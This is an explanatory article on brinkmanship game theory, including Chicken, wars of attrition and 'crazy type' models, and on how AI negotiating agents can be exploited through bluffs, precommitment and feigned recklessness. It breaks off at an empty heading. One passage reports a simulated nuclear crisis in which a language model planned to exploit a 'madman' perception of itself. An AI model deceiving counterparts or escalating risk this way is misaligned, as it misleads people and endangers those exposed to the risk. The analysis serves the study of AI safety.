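# AI agents in brinkmanship contests and how they can be exploited

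## Brinkmanship, Chicken and what it means to exploit an agent

Brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side concede. The word dates from the 1950s, when the American politician Adlai Stevenson used it to criticize Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had said that getting to the verge of war without entering it was a necessary art. Most of the theory grew out of the Cold War nuclear standoff, but people also use the tactic in strikes, price wars and house sales. Having an AI agent bargain for a firm or government creates a new problem, because an opponent may be able to learn how the agent reacts to threats and choose its own threats accordingly. Whether an opponent can gain this way by seeming reckless or by binding itself in advance depends on why such threats work.

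### The threat that leaves something to chance

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, define a threat as a response rule that harms both sides if the threatener has to follow it. A shop's warning that it will match a rival's price cut is easy to believe because the shop would do so anyway. Other threats involve an act that the threatener would never want to carry out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave as examples a driver who threatens to bump any car that does not give way, and a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The driver gains nothing from a collision, even after the other car refuses to move, so an opponent who understands this can ignore the warning. The problem worsens as the mutual damage increases. In the extreme case, a threat to answer a small encroachment with all-out nuclear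 war has almost no credibility, meaning that the other side hardly believes the threatener will carry it out.

Softening a threat from "I will" to "I may" does not help. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that someone who says "I may" admits to still having a choice, which invites the opponent to guess what they will choose. If the opponent defies the threat and nothing happens, the opponent guessed right.

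Schelling's solution was for the threatener to give up part of the choice. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other does not believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the threat becomes more believable, because the danger no longer depends on anyone deciding to drown. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener decides whether to create the risk, but whether disaster follows depends on accident, a third party, panic or a muddled chain of command. The opponent no longer has to believe that the threatener would later make a foolish decision, only that events can get out of hand, which is often plainly true in a crisis.

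In a purer version, Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. The owner starts it and shows the opponent that nobody can switch it off before the opponent complies. A small probability works better than a large one. A threat meant only to deter carries no risk as long as the opponent stays put, so its size hardly matters. The box creates a risk of war as soon as it starts, and a wheel with bad odds might destroy both sides before the opponent had time to give in. A small risk also leaves room for misjudgement. If the threat carries a one-in-twenty chance of war and the opponent turns out to be unable to stop, the threatener still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping. An escape wouldn't discredit the threat either, since a risk that small usually passes without a war.

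For this reason Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, with the two adversaries roped together on it, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Dixit and colleagues call the tactic "a deliberate and controlled loss of control", and they read the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in this light. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba destroyed nothing by itself, but it put American and Soviet forces close together, under orders that neither leader could fully supervise. Before the week was out, air defences in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Dixit and colleagues also stress that the risk put pressure on both governments at once, so an account in which one side threatened and the other complied leaves out the pressure on the side making the threat.

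### The game of Chicken

The simplest formal model of such a contest is Chicken, a two-player game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other yields, and worst if both stand firm. The name comes from two drivers who head towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. The payoffs below are arbitrary numbers that follow this ordering, with player A's payoff first in each pair.

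| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A side's stake is what it gains by prevailing instead of conceding. Here it is 2, the distance from −1 to +1.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If B stands firm, A does better to yield and lose 1 than to stand firm and lose 10. If B yields, A does better to stand firm and gain 1 than to yield and get 0. The same holds for B. So when the players make definite choices, the game has two equilibria, in each of which one player stands firm and the other yields. The peaceful outcome, in which both yield and get 0, is not an equilibrium because either player could get 1 by standing firm instead.

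Each player prefers a different equilibrium, and the payoffs in the table give no reason to favour either one. Any argument for A to stand firm applies equally to B, and if both act on it they crash. In Schelling's version, two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver will back up only if the other will not, so each must guess what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects in turn.

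There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomize. Suppose B stands firm with probability *p*. Yielding then gives A an average of −*p*. Standing firm gives A +1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 11*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.1. If each player stands firm with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. On average, they crash once in a hundred meetings and each loses 0.1 per meeting.

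The one-in-ten figure matters more for what follows than the equilibrium does, because it is the point at which a calculating player changes its move. Above it, A should yield, and below it, A should stand firm. An opponent who wants A to yield only has to raise A's estimate of the chance that it won't swerve above 10%. It doesn't have to prove that it will never swerve. If the crash were worth −1,000 instead of −10, an estimate above one in a thousand would be enough. The worse the crash, then, the easier it is to frighten a player that weighs its losses correctly, provided the player believes the threat at all.

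The payoff table for Chicken leaves out time. Its players choose once, and they are certain to crash if neither yields, whereas a player on Schelling's slope can move a little further down and then reconsider. Dixit and colleagues therefore treat the Cuban missile crisis as Chicken played in real time, where the outcome depends on how much risk each side accepts before giving way.

Brinkmanship also occurs outside war. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) describes contests in which each side decides how far to escalate while a disaster that neither controls draws nearer. It finds the same structure in price wars that threaten the survival of firms and in leadership struggles that damage the organisation the rivals want to lead. Animals that fight over food while risking injury or a predator are in a similar position. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) model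 labour disputes as Chicken, where a strike happens if union and employer both hold out. In their model each side has to hold out now and then, which fits the economist John Hicks's old observation that a union that never strikes may lose the ability to organise a formidable strike. In a house sale the disaster is only a lost deal. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, in a culture where certain words make an offer final. The buyer commits to $16,000, the seller commits to $19,000, and their letters cross. No sale takes place, although both would have preferred some price in between.

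### Principals and delegates

The principal is the person, firm or state that an AI agent bargains for, and the delegate is the agent itself. Schelling saw two ways in which bargaining through another person changes a contest. If the other side can see that an agent cannot change its instructions, those instructions make its position firm. An agent may also have its own reasons for standing firm. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

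A principal who uses an AI delegate makes the main decision before the contest starts. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then deploy those systems without consulting each other. Each company chooses a policy, a rule that maps everything the delegate has observed to what it does next. That rule determines whether the delegate later yields or stands firm, so an opponent who can work out the rule can predict what the delegate will do.

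The principal may not know the rule very well either. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what a principal specifies and what an agent does when it runs. A principal may intend fair dealing or firmness, but the result depends on how the agent interprets the instruction during a negotiation. Unlike a human employee, who usually knows an organisation's unwritten standards and fears the consequences of breaking them, an AI agent has only the standards it was given and faces no real penalty. Reid and colleagues list "policy exploitation" among the resulting dangers, in which an agent finds a flaw in the opposing agent and builds its strategy around it. They expect this most where one side has the more capable agent or better information.

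### What counts as exploitation

Research on games such as poker offers an exact definition of exploitability as a starting point. These games are zero-sum, meaning one player's winnings are the other's losses, and each has a "value", the average result when both sides play perfectly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses the standard measure, which defines a strategy's exploitability as how much more than that value an opponent wins by playing the best possible reply. In rock–paper–scissors for a dollar, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of one dollar a round, and a player who mixes the three evenly has an exploitability of zero.

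Chicken has no such value to measure from, because a player gets +1, −1 or −0.1 depending on which of the three equilibria is played. A crash also hurts both sides, so an opponent's gain need not equal the principal's loss, and the definition has to mention both. A delegate is exploitable if knowing its policy lets an opponent switch to behaviour that raises the opponent's own payoff and lowers the principal's. The comparison is with what the same opponent, with the same stake and options, would have done without knowing the policy. The principal's loss from the switch measures how exploitable the delegate is.

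**Yielding to a bluff.** The opponent intends to swerve but gives the impression that it will stand firm, and the delegate's estimate of the chance that it will do so rises above one in ten. The delegate yields and its principal gets −1, when standing firm would have brought +1. The opponent may feign a hard bargaining position or an unstable temper, and the second tactic is the subject of the "madman theory". Language models already produce this type of reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which one model judged that an accidental escalation had made it seem more risk-prone to its rival than it was. It planned to "leverage this 'madman' perception" to secure its territorial gains.

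**Yielding to a real precommitment.** Precommitment means removing one's own option to concede before the other side chooses, as when a driver throws out the steering wheel. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 announces a limit of $16,000. This alone is a bluff, because the buyer would still gain by paying anything under $20,000. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 on paying more than $16,000, any price above that limit costs the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. A delegate that yields to a binding commitment like this makes the better choice at that point, since yielding gives it −1 and crashing gives it −10. Its weakness is the policy of yielding, because the opponent made the commitment knowing that the delegate would give way. If the delegate were known to stand firm regardless,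 the same commitment would lead to a crash.

Stastny and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in trained agents. In one of their games, two players get nothing unless they settle on the same option. One option gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, and the other gives each player 2. Either choice can be defended on principle, since the first gives the larger total and the second is better for the worse-off player. Agents trained on different principles often failed to agree. Agents that could switch principles did much better, but a flexible agent that met a rigid one ended up playing by the rigid one's principle. A flexible first player could therefore get 2 instead of 4 without being deceived. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation. It is hard to see how a delegate could escape it entirely, because a stubborn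 opponent benefits from the same readiness to adjust that prevents a crash.

**Taking risks against an opponent wrongly judged timid.** The delegate can also underestimate the chance that its opponent will stand firm. If its estimate stays below one in ten, it stands firm, and when the opponent does too, the payoffs in the table make the result a disaster for both. Neither has exploited the other in that case. It becomes exploitation when the opponent stands to gain from the delegate's overconfidence. The opponent may suffer less from the disaster than it pretends, or the contest may run in stages, so that the delegate commits itself further at each stage and then has to retreat on worse terms than it could have had at the start.

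Li and Huang's poker experiments show how an agent that tries to exploit a weak opponent can become vulnerable to a strong one. They gave two programs the same estimate of an opponent's errors in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. One program mixed an all-out response to those errors into its safe strategy, and a perfect adversary could have taken 2.04 chips a hand from it. The other tested each complete strategy against a worst-case opponent before playing it, and a perfect adversary could have taken 0.15 chips a hand. Poker has no outcome that is disastrous for both players, so the numbers do not carry over to Chicken, but the mechanism plausibly does, because in both games the agent risks its safety on a guess about its opponent.

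### A weak position is a different thing

A principal can do badly without anyone exploiting its delegate. For example, if the union has no savings and the employer has a full warehouse, the employer's payoff from a strike might be −0.5 instead of −10, with the rest of the table unchanged. The employer then does better by standing firm whatever the union does, so the game is no longer Chicken. It gets +1 rather than 0 if the union yields, and −0.5 rather than −1 if the union strikes. The union's best result is −1, and no delegate could get more. The employer doesn't need to know anything about the union's negotiator, so there is no tailoring and no exploitation.

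The same −1 can therefore have different causes. It may be the best that any delegate could have achieved in that seat, or the result of a bluff that a better delegate would have called. The delegate's reputation for giving way may also have led the opponent to bind itself in the first place. If the opponent bound itself before knowing whom it would face, the case is like the full warehouse, because nothing in the delegate's policy prompted the commitment. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for individual users, found that even reaching an agreement does not show that the agent represented its user faithfully. To tell exploitation from weakness, an experimenter has to keep the payoffs fixed and either put a different delegate in the same seat or have the same opponent play without knowing the delegate's policy.

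## Models of a contest in shared risk

Game theorists call Chicken played in real time a war of attrition, because each side tries to outlast the other while the danger grows. Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) and Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) present early versions for nuclear crises. Sorokin and Winter use payoffs simple enough that a reader can calculate the chance of disaster by hand.

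### When to give way

Each of two sides has a stake, *x*, that only it knows. The side that concedes first gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus its stake. If disaster strikes before either concedes, both get 0. The stake is therefore the ratio of what a side gains by prevailing to what it loses in a disaster, both compared with conceding. With a stake of 0.5, prevailing would add half as much as disaster would take away.

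Before the contest, each side picks a concession point, the accumulated risk at which it will give way. Accumulated hazard, *h*, measures escalation by adding up the small chances of disaster so far, each conditional on no earlier disaster. The chance of having avoided disaster is then e⁻ʰ, which is 90.5% at a hazard of 0.1 and 36.8% at a hazard of 1.

Suppose both sides follow the same rule, under which a side with a higher stake holds out longer. Let *h*(*x*) be the hazard at which a side with stake *x* gives way. When the hazard reaches *h*(*x*), any opponent with a stake below *x* has already conceded, so a remaining opponent must have a stake above *x*. A side with stake *x* now considers holding out slightly longer, until the hazard reaches *h*(*x* + d*x*).

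Waiting might pay off because the opponent might concede in that short stretch. If *F*(*x*) is the share of possible opponents with stakes below *x*, and *f*(*x*) is how densely stakes cluster around *x*, the chance of this is *f*(*x*)d*x* / (1 − *F*(*x*)). The side would then get 1 + *x* instead of 1, a gain of *x*. Waiting also adds a chance *h*′(*x*)d*x* of disaster, which would cost the side the 1 it could have had by conceding. If the expected gain were larger than the expected loss, the side should wait longer. If it were smaller, the side should have stopped earlier. At the best concession point they are equal:

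*h*′(*x*) = *x* · *f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*))

The side with the lowest possible stake concedes at once, since it cannot expect to outlast anyone. That gives the starting value of *h*, and adding up the increments from there gives every other side's concession point.

Dixit and colleagues find a similar balance in their model of the Cuban missile crisis, which has one step for each of the thirteen days. They fix the value of winning, *W*, and the harm from losing, *L*, but each side alone knows how much harm, *C*, a catastrophe would do it. The chance of catastrophe rises daily, so the players who fear it most concede first, leaving tougher ones. On the last day, catastrophe is certain if neither side concedes. A player is then indifferent between conceding and holding out when the expected gain from holding out equals the expected extra loss, or *qW* = (1 − *q*)(*C* − *L*), where *q* is the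 chance that the opponent concedes that day.

### A worked example

Let stakes be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely. Then *F*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = 1, and the rule becomes

*h*′(*x*) = *x* / (1 − *x*) = 1 / (1 − *x*) − 1.

Integrating from 0 gives *h*(*x*) = −ln(1 − *x*) − *x*. The chance of having avoided disaster by that point is e⁻ʰ = (1 − *x*)eˣ. For a stake of 0.5, this is 0.5 × 1.6487 ≈ 0.824, so the side will accept a risk of disaster of about 17.6% before giving way.

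The table compares this planned risk with a state's resolve, which Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike the state would run to prevail. With the payoffs used here, a side that could guarantee victory with a single gamble would accept a risk of up to *x* / (1 + *x*).

| Stake | Risk accepted before conceding | Greatest single risk worth taking for certain victory |
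|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 | 47.1% | 42.9% |
| 0.9 | 75.4% | 47.4% |

Sides with low stakes stop well short of their resolve, because they expect most remaining opponents to outlast them. Sides with a stake above about 0.71 plan to go past their resolve if they have to. A side with a stake of 0.9 would refuse a single gamble with a 75% chance of disaster, yet its best plan is to go on until the total risk reaches 75% if the opponent keeps holding out. This is because each extra step is worth its own small risk, and the risk already survived no longer counts. A principal who approves a delegate's reasoning one step at a time can therefore run a total risk that they would have refused as a single gamble.

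Most contests end much earlier, because the side with the lower stake gives way first. The chance that both stakes exceed *x* is (1 − *x*)², so the lower of the two has density 2(1 − *x*). Multiplying this by the chance of safety at each concession point, and adding up over all stakes, gives the chance that someone concedes in time:

2 ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)² eˣ d*x* = 2(2e − 5) = 4e − 10 ≈ 0.873

Disaster therefore occurs in about 12.7% of contests. Each side's average payoff is 3e − 7, about 1.155. If they had instead tossed a coin at the start to decide who would concede, each would have averaged 1.25. The side that values the prize more usually wins the contest, but the loss from disasters is greater than the gain from the prize going to that side.

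Now let the stakes run from 0 to 2. Here *f*(*x*) = 1/2 and 1 − *F*(*x*) = 1 − *x*/2, so *h*′(*x*) = *x* / (2 − *x*) and the chance of safety at a side's concession point is (1 − *x*/2)²eˣ. The lower stake has density 1 − *x*/2, and the chance of peace is

∫₀² (1 − *x*/2)³ eˣ d*x* = (3e² − 19) / 4 ≈ 0.792.

Disaster now occurs in about 20.8% of contests. A side with a middling stake, which is now 1 instead of 0.5, accepts a risk of 32.0% instead of 17.6%. But a side whose stake is still 0.5 accepts only 7.3%, because an opponent who has not yet conceded is now more likely to have a much higher stake and so is less likely to concede soon. The point at which a delegate concedes therefore depends on its beliefs about the opponent as well as on what its principal stands to gain.

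These percentages are large because the stakes are large compared with the loss from a disaster. If the highest possible stake were a hundredth of that loss, the same calculation would give a disaster in about one contest in 600.

### Faster escalation and higher stakes

These calculations don't depend on how quickly escalation turns into risk. If each day of a crisis becomes more dangerous, both sides concede after fewer days, having run the same total risk. Sorokin and Winter credit this neutrality result to Nalebuff, who showed it for the damage that a nuclear contest does. They conclude that if hotlines, buffer zones and tighter control over launch authority only slow the growth of risk, the sides will stay in the contest for longer and the chance of disaster will be the same. Such measures may still help in other ways, such as making a disaster less severe.

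That conclusion holds only if both sides know about the change and adjust to it exactly. A delegate with a fixed limit of, say, ten rounds would not adjust, so a slower growth of risk would make its contests safer.

Higher stakes make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter compare uniformly distributed stakes with a case in which low stakes are rarer and the average stake rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The share of contests ending in disaster rises from 12.7% to 19.5%. Although both sides have more to win, each side's average payoff falls from 1.155 to 1.120 because each holds out for longer.

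### Does the more resolved side win?

If everyone knows which side is more resolved, Powell's 2003 account predicts no crisis. The less resolved state would have to back down eventually, so it does better to back down before running any risk. A crisis can occur only if each side thinks it may be the more resolved one. Powell also argues that brinkmanship does not require boldness. States may hate raising the risk and still do it because they hate backing down more.

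In a "contest of nerves", the sides' actions affect the settlement and the risk of war but have no direct costs that vary with resolve, meaning how little a side minds war. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, found that a side with more resolve takes greater risks and does better on average in every such contest, however the moves and offers are arranged. In their example, a defender can answer a challenge mildly, keeping 40% of a disputed asset at a 5% risk of war, or strongly, keeping 75% at a 20% risk. A defender for whom war is worth −2 averages 0.28 from the mild answer and 0.20 from the strong one. If war is worth −1, the averages are 0.33 and 0.40, so this more resolved defender takes the larger risk.

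In Powell's 1988 model, the more resolved state may lose, and greater resolve may even leave a state worse off. These results probably differ from Kenkel and Schram's because the comparisons differ. Kenkel and Schram compare two versions of the same side that the opponent cannot tell apart. When the opponent knows that a side's resolve has risen, the opponent also changes its behaviour, which can cancel the advantage of greater resolve.

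Kenkel and Schram then allowed for actions that do more than create danger. Western arms for Ukraine raise the risk of a wider war, but governments send them mainly to change the fighting. A side that minds war less may not need the riskier measures if it can also carry out limited ones more easily. In a second example built on this assumption, the more resolved defender prefers the mild response (a utility of 0.275 against 0.18), and the less resolved one prefers the dangerous response (0.04 against −0.085). A delegate that treats every large risk as a sign of high resolve would mistake the less resolved defender for the more resolved one.

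### Knowing one's own stake

In the models so far, each side knows exactly what winning would be worth. A delegate may have only a rough idea, because its principal described the goal vaguely or never worked out its value. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens when sides estimate their own stakes more accurately, while the average estimate stays the same and neither side learns anything about the other.

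At the opposite extreme from full knowledge, each side knows only the average stake, *m*. Both then have the same estimate, and in equilibrium each concedes at a random moment. For the other side to be willing to wait, the chance of a concession in each short interval, multiplied by *m*, must equal the added chance of disaster. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of 1/*m* per unit of hazard. Because disaster arrives at a rate of 1, the chance of peace is 2 / (2 + *m*). The table compares this with the result under full knowledge for three ranges of stakes.

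| Range of stakes | Disasters when each side knows only the average | Disasters when each side knows its own stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| 0 to 2 | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| 0 to 10 | 71.4% | 46.7% |

Sorokin and Winter prove a general result: when two sides in the same position both become better informed about their own stakes, the chance of peace rises and so does each side's average payoff. The average hazard that each side plans to accept stays the same, but the plans vary more. Some sides learn that the prize is worth little to them and leave early, while others learn that it is worth a lot and plan to stay. Early leavers matter more because the contest ends when either side leaves. With stakes between 0 and 1, the average hazard planned up to the first concession falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

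The result is weaker when only one side learns more. If the two sides start from equal positions, a small improvement on one side still makes peace more likely, but by half as much as the same improvement on both. If they start from unequal positions, it can make peace less likely.

In Sorokin and Winter's example, one side knows its stake exactly, while the other's information about its own stake gradually gets worse. The chance of peace first falls and then rises, reaching 99.9987% when nearly all of the second side's estimates are close to one half. Peace is almost certain then because the badly informed side concedes almost immediately. That side almost never has reason to believe its stake is close to 1, while the informed side sometimes knows that its own is, so the badly informed side has little hope of outlasting its rival. Sorokin and Winter do not rank the two sides' payoffs in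 general, but in this extreme case the informed side clearly does better. It collects its prize nearly every time and averages close to 1.5, while the other gets little more than the 1 it would have had by conceding at the outset.

A delegate with only a vague idea of its principal's stake can therefore do harm in two ways. It makes disasters more common when its opponent is equally uninformed. If the opponent is well informed, the delegate may avoid disaster by conceding everything, which would look excellent if it were judged by how many disasters it avoided.

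All of this assumes that the estimates are right on average, but a delegate's may not be. If the principal's true stake in the first worked example is 0.5 but the delegate acts as if it were 0.9, the principal's average payoff falls from 1.122 to 1.083, and the chance of disaster rises from 11.5% to 27.0%. If the delegate instead acts as if the stake were 0.1, the chance of disaster falls to 0.5%, but the average payoff falls to 1.045. An error towards boldness therefore lowers this principal's average payoff less than an equally large error towards caution. A principal who chose between the two delegates by average payoff would pick the more dangerous one, and anyone else whom the disaster would hurt would bear the extra risk.

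### Steady payments under a small threat

In the models above, a single concession ends the contest. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004, journal version 2008), study an aggressor that can make new demands after a concession. They find that the aggressor's power depends heavily on whether it can threaten a small chance of war or only war itself.

An aggressor whose only threat is a war that would hurt both sides has the credibility problem that Schelling described. Schwarz and Sonin show that the victim then pays nothing in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

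Now suppose the aggressor can take an action that starts a war with some probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing. They compare this to shooting over someone's head. In the equilibrium they describe, the victim makes steady payments. If the victim stops, the aggressor takes the risky action repeatedly until the payments resume. If the aggressor ever lets a missed payment go unpunished, the victim concludes that the aggressor will never act and stops paying for good.

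An example with invented numbers shows why the aggressor would carry out its threat. Suppose war would make the aggressor lose 10 a year from then on and the victim 20 a year, and the risky action carries a 5% chance of war. The victim has been paying 2 a year and now misses a payment. If the aggressor does nothing, it gets 0 from then on. If it takes the risk, it has a 5% chance of losing 10 a year and a 95% chance of receiving 2 a year, an average of +1.4, so it acts. The victim would lose an average of 2.9 a year from the gamble, more than the 2 it would pay, so it pays. If the action made war certain, the aggressor would be choosing between −10 and 0, and its threat would not be credible. If the risk is small enough, the payments can approach 20 a year, the victim's full loss from war.

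Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England. The court dismissed the demand because publishing the letters would have embarrassed the king but also ruined d'Eon. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints, any of which might have led the British to the rest, and the court granted d'Eon an allowance.

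The victim has to keep paying because an aggressor that receives a lump sum can take the money and repeat its demand. Regular payments give the aggressor something to lose by starting a war. But they may also make it stronger, and so able to demand more. Schwarz and Sonin find that a lasting bargain may then be impossible if both sides are risk-averse, since the victim may prefer an early war to ever larger payments.

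The same game also has an equilibrium in which the victim never pays and the aggressor never acts. In others, the aggressor takes the risky action every few years to keep its threat believable. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other, not on the payoffs. The aggressor runs the risk only because it expects payments to resume, so a delegate known to resume them gives it a reason to start. The model also requires each side to see everything the other does. If the victim fails to notice a risky act, the aggressor runs the same risk and gains nothing.

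### Appetite for risk

The sides in Schwarz and Sonin's brinkmanship model are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. In *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, Hwang (2025) studies how brinkmanship changes with the risk preference of the side that uses it. In each period of Hwang's game, a proposer makes an offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing for that period. The proposer does not know how little the responder would settle for. In this game, brinkmanship means opening with a low offer that only a weak responder would accept.

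Hwang finds that the proposer engages in brinkmanship only if it likes risk enough. On a scale where 0 is risk-neutral and negative numbers mean a taste for risk, the brinkmanship equilibrium exists only below about −0.32 for one set of parameters. An equilibrium in which the proposer plays safe exists above about −0.09, so a risk-neutral proposer would not gamble.

Even a proposer willing to gamble tends to fail, because the responder is thinking about later rounds. If the responder accepts a low offer, it reveals that it is weak, and the proposer will make every later offer as low as it can. The opening offer therefore has to compensate a weak responder for revealing its type. Suppose the weakest responder would settle for 0 and the toughest wants 10, there is a 20% chance that the proposer can concede 10, and the responder values each period at 0.6 of the one before. By Hwang's formula,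 the opening offer must then be 3, although the weakest responder would take 0 once the proposer knew its type. Often the compensation is too large to be worth offering.

Hwang's condition does not apply to every contest. In Hwang's model, a proposer that can meet the toughest responder's demand can safely make an offer that every responder would accept, so it needs an extra reason to gamble. In Sorokin and Winter's contest, the only safe move is to concede, and risk-neutral sides run large risks. In both models, though, a principal that chooses a delegate also chooses its attitude to risk. A delegate that values only victory, and treats conceding and disaster as equally bad, would never have a reason to concede.

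### What the models assume

These models assume that both sides are highly rational. Each chooses its best response to the other's rule and expects the other to do the same. The models also assume a great deal of common knowledge, which means that both sides know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on. In Sorokin and Winter's contest, the payoffs, the range of possible stakes and the way risk grows with escalation are common knowledge. Only the individual stakes are private, and they are independent, so a side that learns its own stake learns nothing about its rival's. The results on information therefore do not apply when, for example, both sides want the same oil field and neither knows how much oil is in it.

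In a real crisis, even people on the same side can disagree widely about the risk of war, which the models treat as known to both governments. Dixit and colleagues report that during the Cuban missile crisis, Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the American working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. President Kennedy put it at 20% on the day the blockade began, at least twenty times their estimate that same week, and a later estimate attributed to Kennedy was between one in three and even. The junior staff had reasoned that American superiority would force the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down, and they did not know how far events were slipping out of their leaders' control.

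Neither government was a single player. General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points towards Soviet airspace without Kennedy's authorization. A local Soviet commander read Moscow's orders too broadly and shot down the American U-2. Moves like these add risk that no leader chose and mislead the opponent about what the leader will accept.

Some of the simplifications are about what a side can do. In Sorokin and Winter's model, each side can only continue or concede. Neither can offer a compromise like the one that ended the Cuban crisis, in which the United States promised not to invade and privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. In a later paper, Powell points out that military strength plays almost no part in standard models of brinkmanship, largely by assumption.

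The contest has several equilibria, including unequal ones between identical sides, so selecting one requires a further assumption. Sorokin and Winter assume that each side has the same tiny chance of being a type that never concedes, and then let that chance shrink to zero.

An opponent can exploit a delegate if the delegate departs from that equilibrium, if its concession point leaks, or if the opponent can change the delegate's beliefs. In the worked example, an opponent who persuaded the delegate that high stakes were common would make it concede much sooner, even though the opponent's own stakes were no higher than before.

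## Models of opponents who may be reckless

An opponent can also pressure a delegate by seeming not to weigh its own losses. The models below assume that most opponents do weigh their losses, but add a reckless type that never concedes, however much it stands to lose. Even if reckless opponents are very rare, a delegate that cannot rule them out has to allow for them, and a calculating opponent can try to appear reckless.

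### How small a chance is enough

In the Chicken game described earlier, standing firm is better than swerving only if the opponent stands firm with probability below 10%. If a crash gives each side a payoff of −*C* instead of −10, the threshold becomes 1/*C*, so it falls to 1% when *C* is 100.

Suppose both sides know that 2% of opponents are reckless and the rest are calculating. If a crash has a payoff of −10, either side may still yield. If the payoff is −100, the 2% alone is above the threshold, so the delegate yields whatever it believes about the other 98%. Calculating opponents can work this out, so they stand firm too and collect +1. A 2% chance that one side is reckless therefore determines which side yields, which the payoffs in Chicken alone did not.

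The thresholds are higher if the opponent can wait to see what the delegate does. A calculating opponent then does the opposite of what the delegate does, so a delegate that swerves is certain to lose 1. Driving on is better as long as the chance of facing a reckless opponent is below 2 / (*C* + 1). That is about 18% if *C*, the loss from a crash, is 10, and 2% if it is 100.

### A rational reason to seem mad

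*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models a conflict in which a calculating leader can imitate a reckless one. In the paper's simplest example, a challenger either attacks a defender or leaves it in peace. If attacked, the defender either surrenders or retaliates. If the defender retaliates, the challenger either accepts an armistice or escalates to total war. The payoffs below are for a case in which the challenger is stronger.

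| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| Attack, then surrender | 3 | 1 |
| Attack, retaliation, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Attack, retaliation, total war | 0 | 0 |

If both sides are rational and this is common knowledge, peace is certain. A challenger facing retaliation would choose the armistice over total war. The defender therefore expects a payoff of 1.1 from retaliating and 1 from surrendering, so it would retaliate. The challenger foresees this and does not attack, because it expects 1.9 from attacking and gets 2 from peace.

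Acharya and Grillo then introduce a 1% chance that the challenger is crazy, meaning that it always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. After an attack, the defender does better to surrender if the chance that the challenger is crazy is above one in eleven, about 9.1%. In equilibrium, a rational challenger cannot always stay peaceful, because then only crazy challengers would attack, the defender would always surrender, and a rational challenger would gain by attacking. It cannot always attack either, because an attack would then leave the chance of craziness at 1%, and the defender would retaliate.

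The rational challenger attacks just often enough to leave the defender indifferent between retaliating and not. Out of 1,000 challengers, 10 are crazy and attack, and about 100 of the 990 rational ones also attack, so one attacker in eleven is crazy. The defender retaliates against ten attacks in eleven, which leaves the rational challenger indifferent between attacking and not. War breaks out about 10% of the time, ten times the chance that the challenger is crazy, and both leaders are rational in about ten out of eleven wars.

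The rational challenger gains nothing from this on average, since it gets 2 whether it attacks or not. The defender's average falls from 3 to 2.78. The defender would do much worse with a delegate that surrendered too readily. If challengers knew that the delegate surrendered whenever it put the chance of craziness above 0.5%, every rational challenger would attack and get 3, leaving the defender with 1. This is exploitation in the sense defined earlier, and it can happen even if the delegate is right about how common crazy challengers are.

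Military strength makes imitation less attractive. If an armistice were worth 2 to the defender and 1 to the challenger, rational challengers would attack about 1% of the time, and the chance of war would fall from 10% to 1%.

### When the imitation pays

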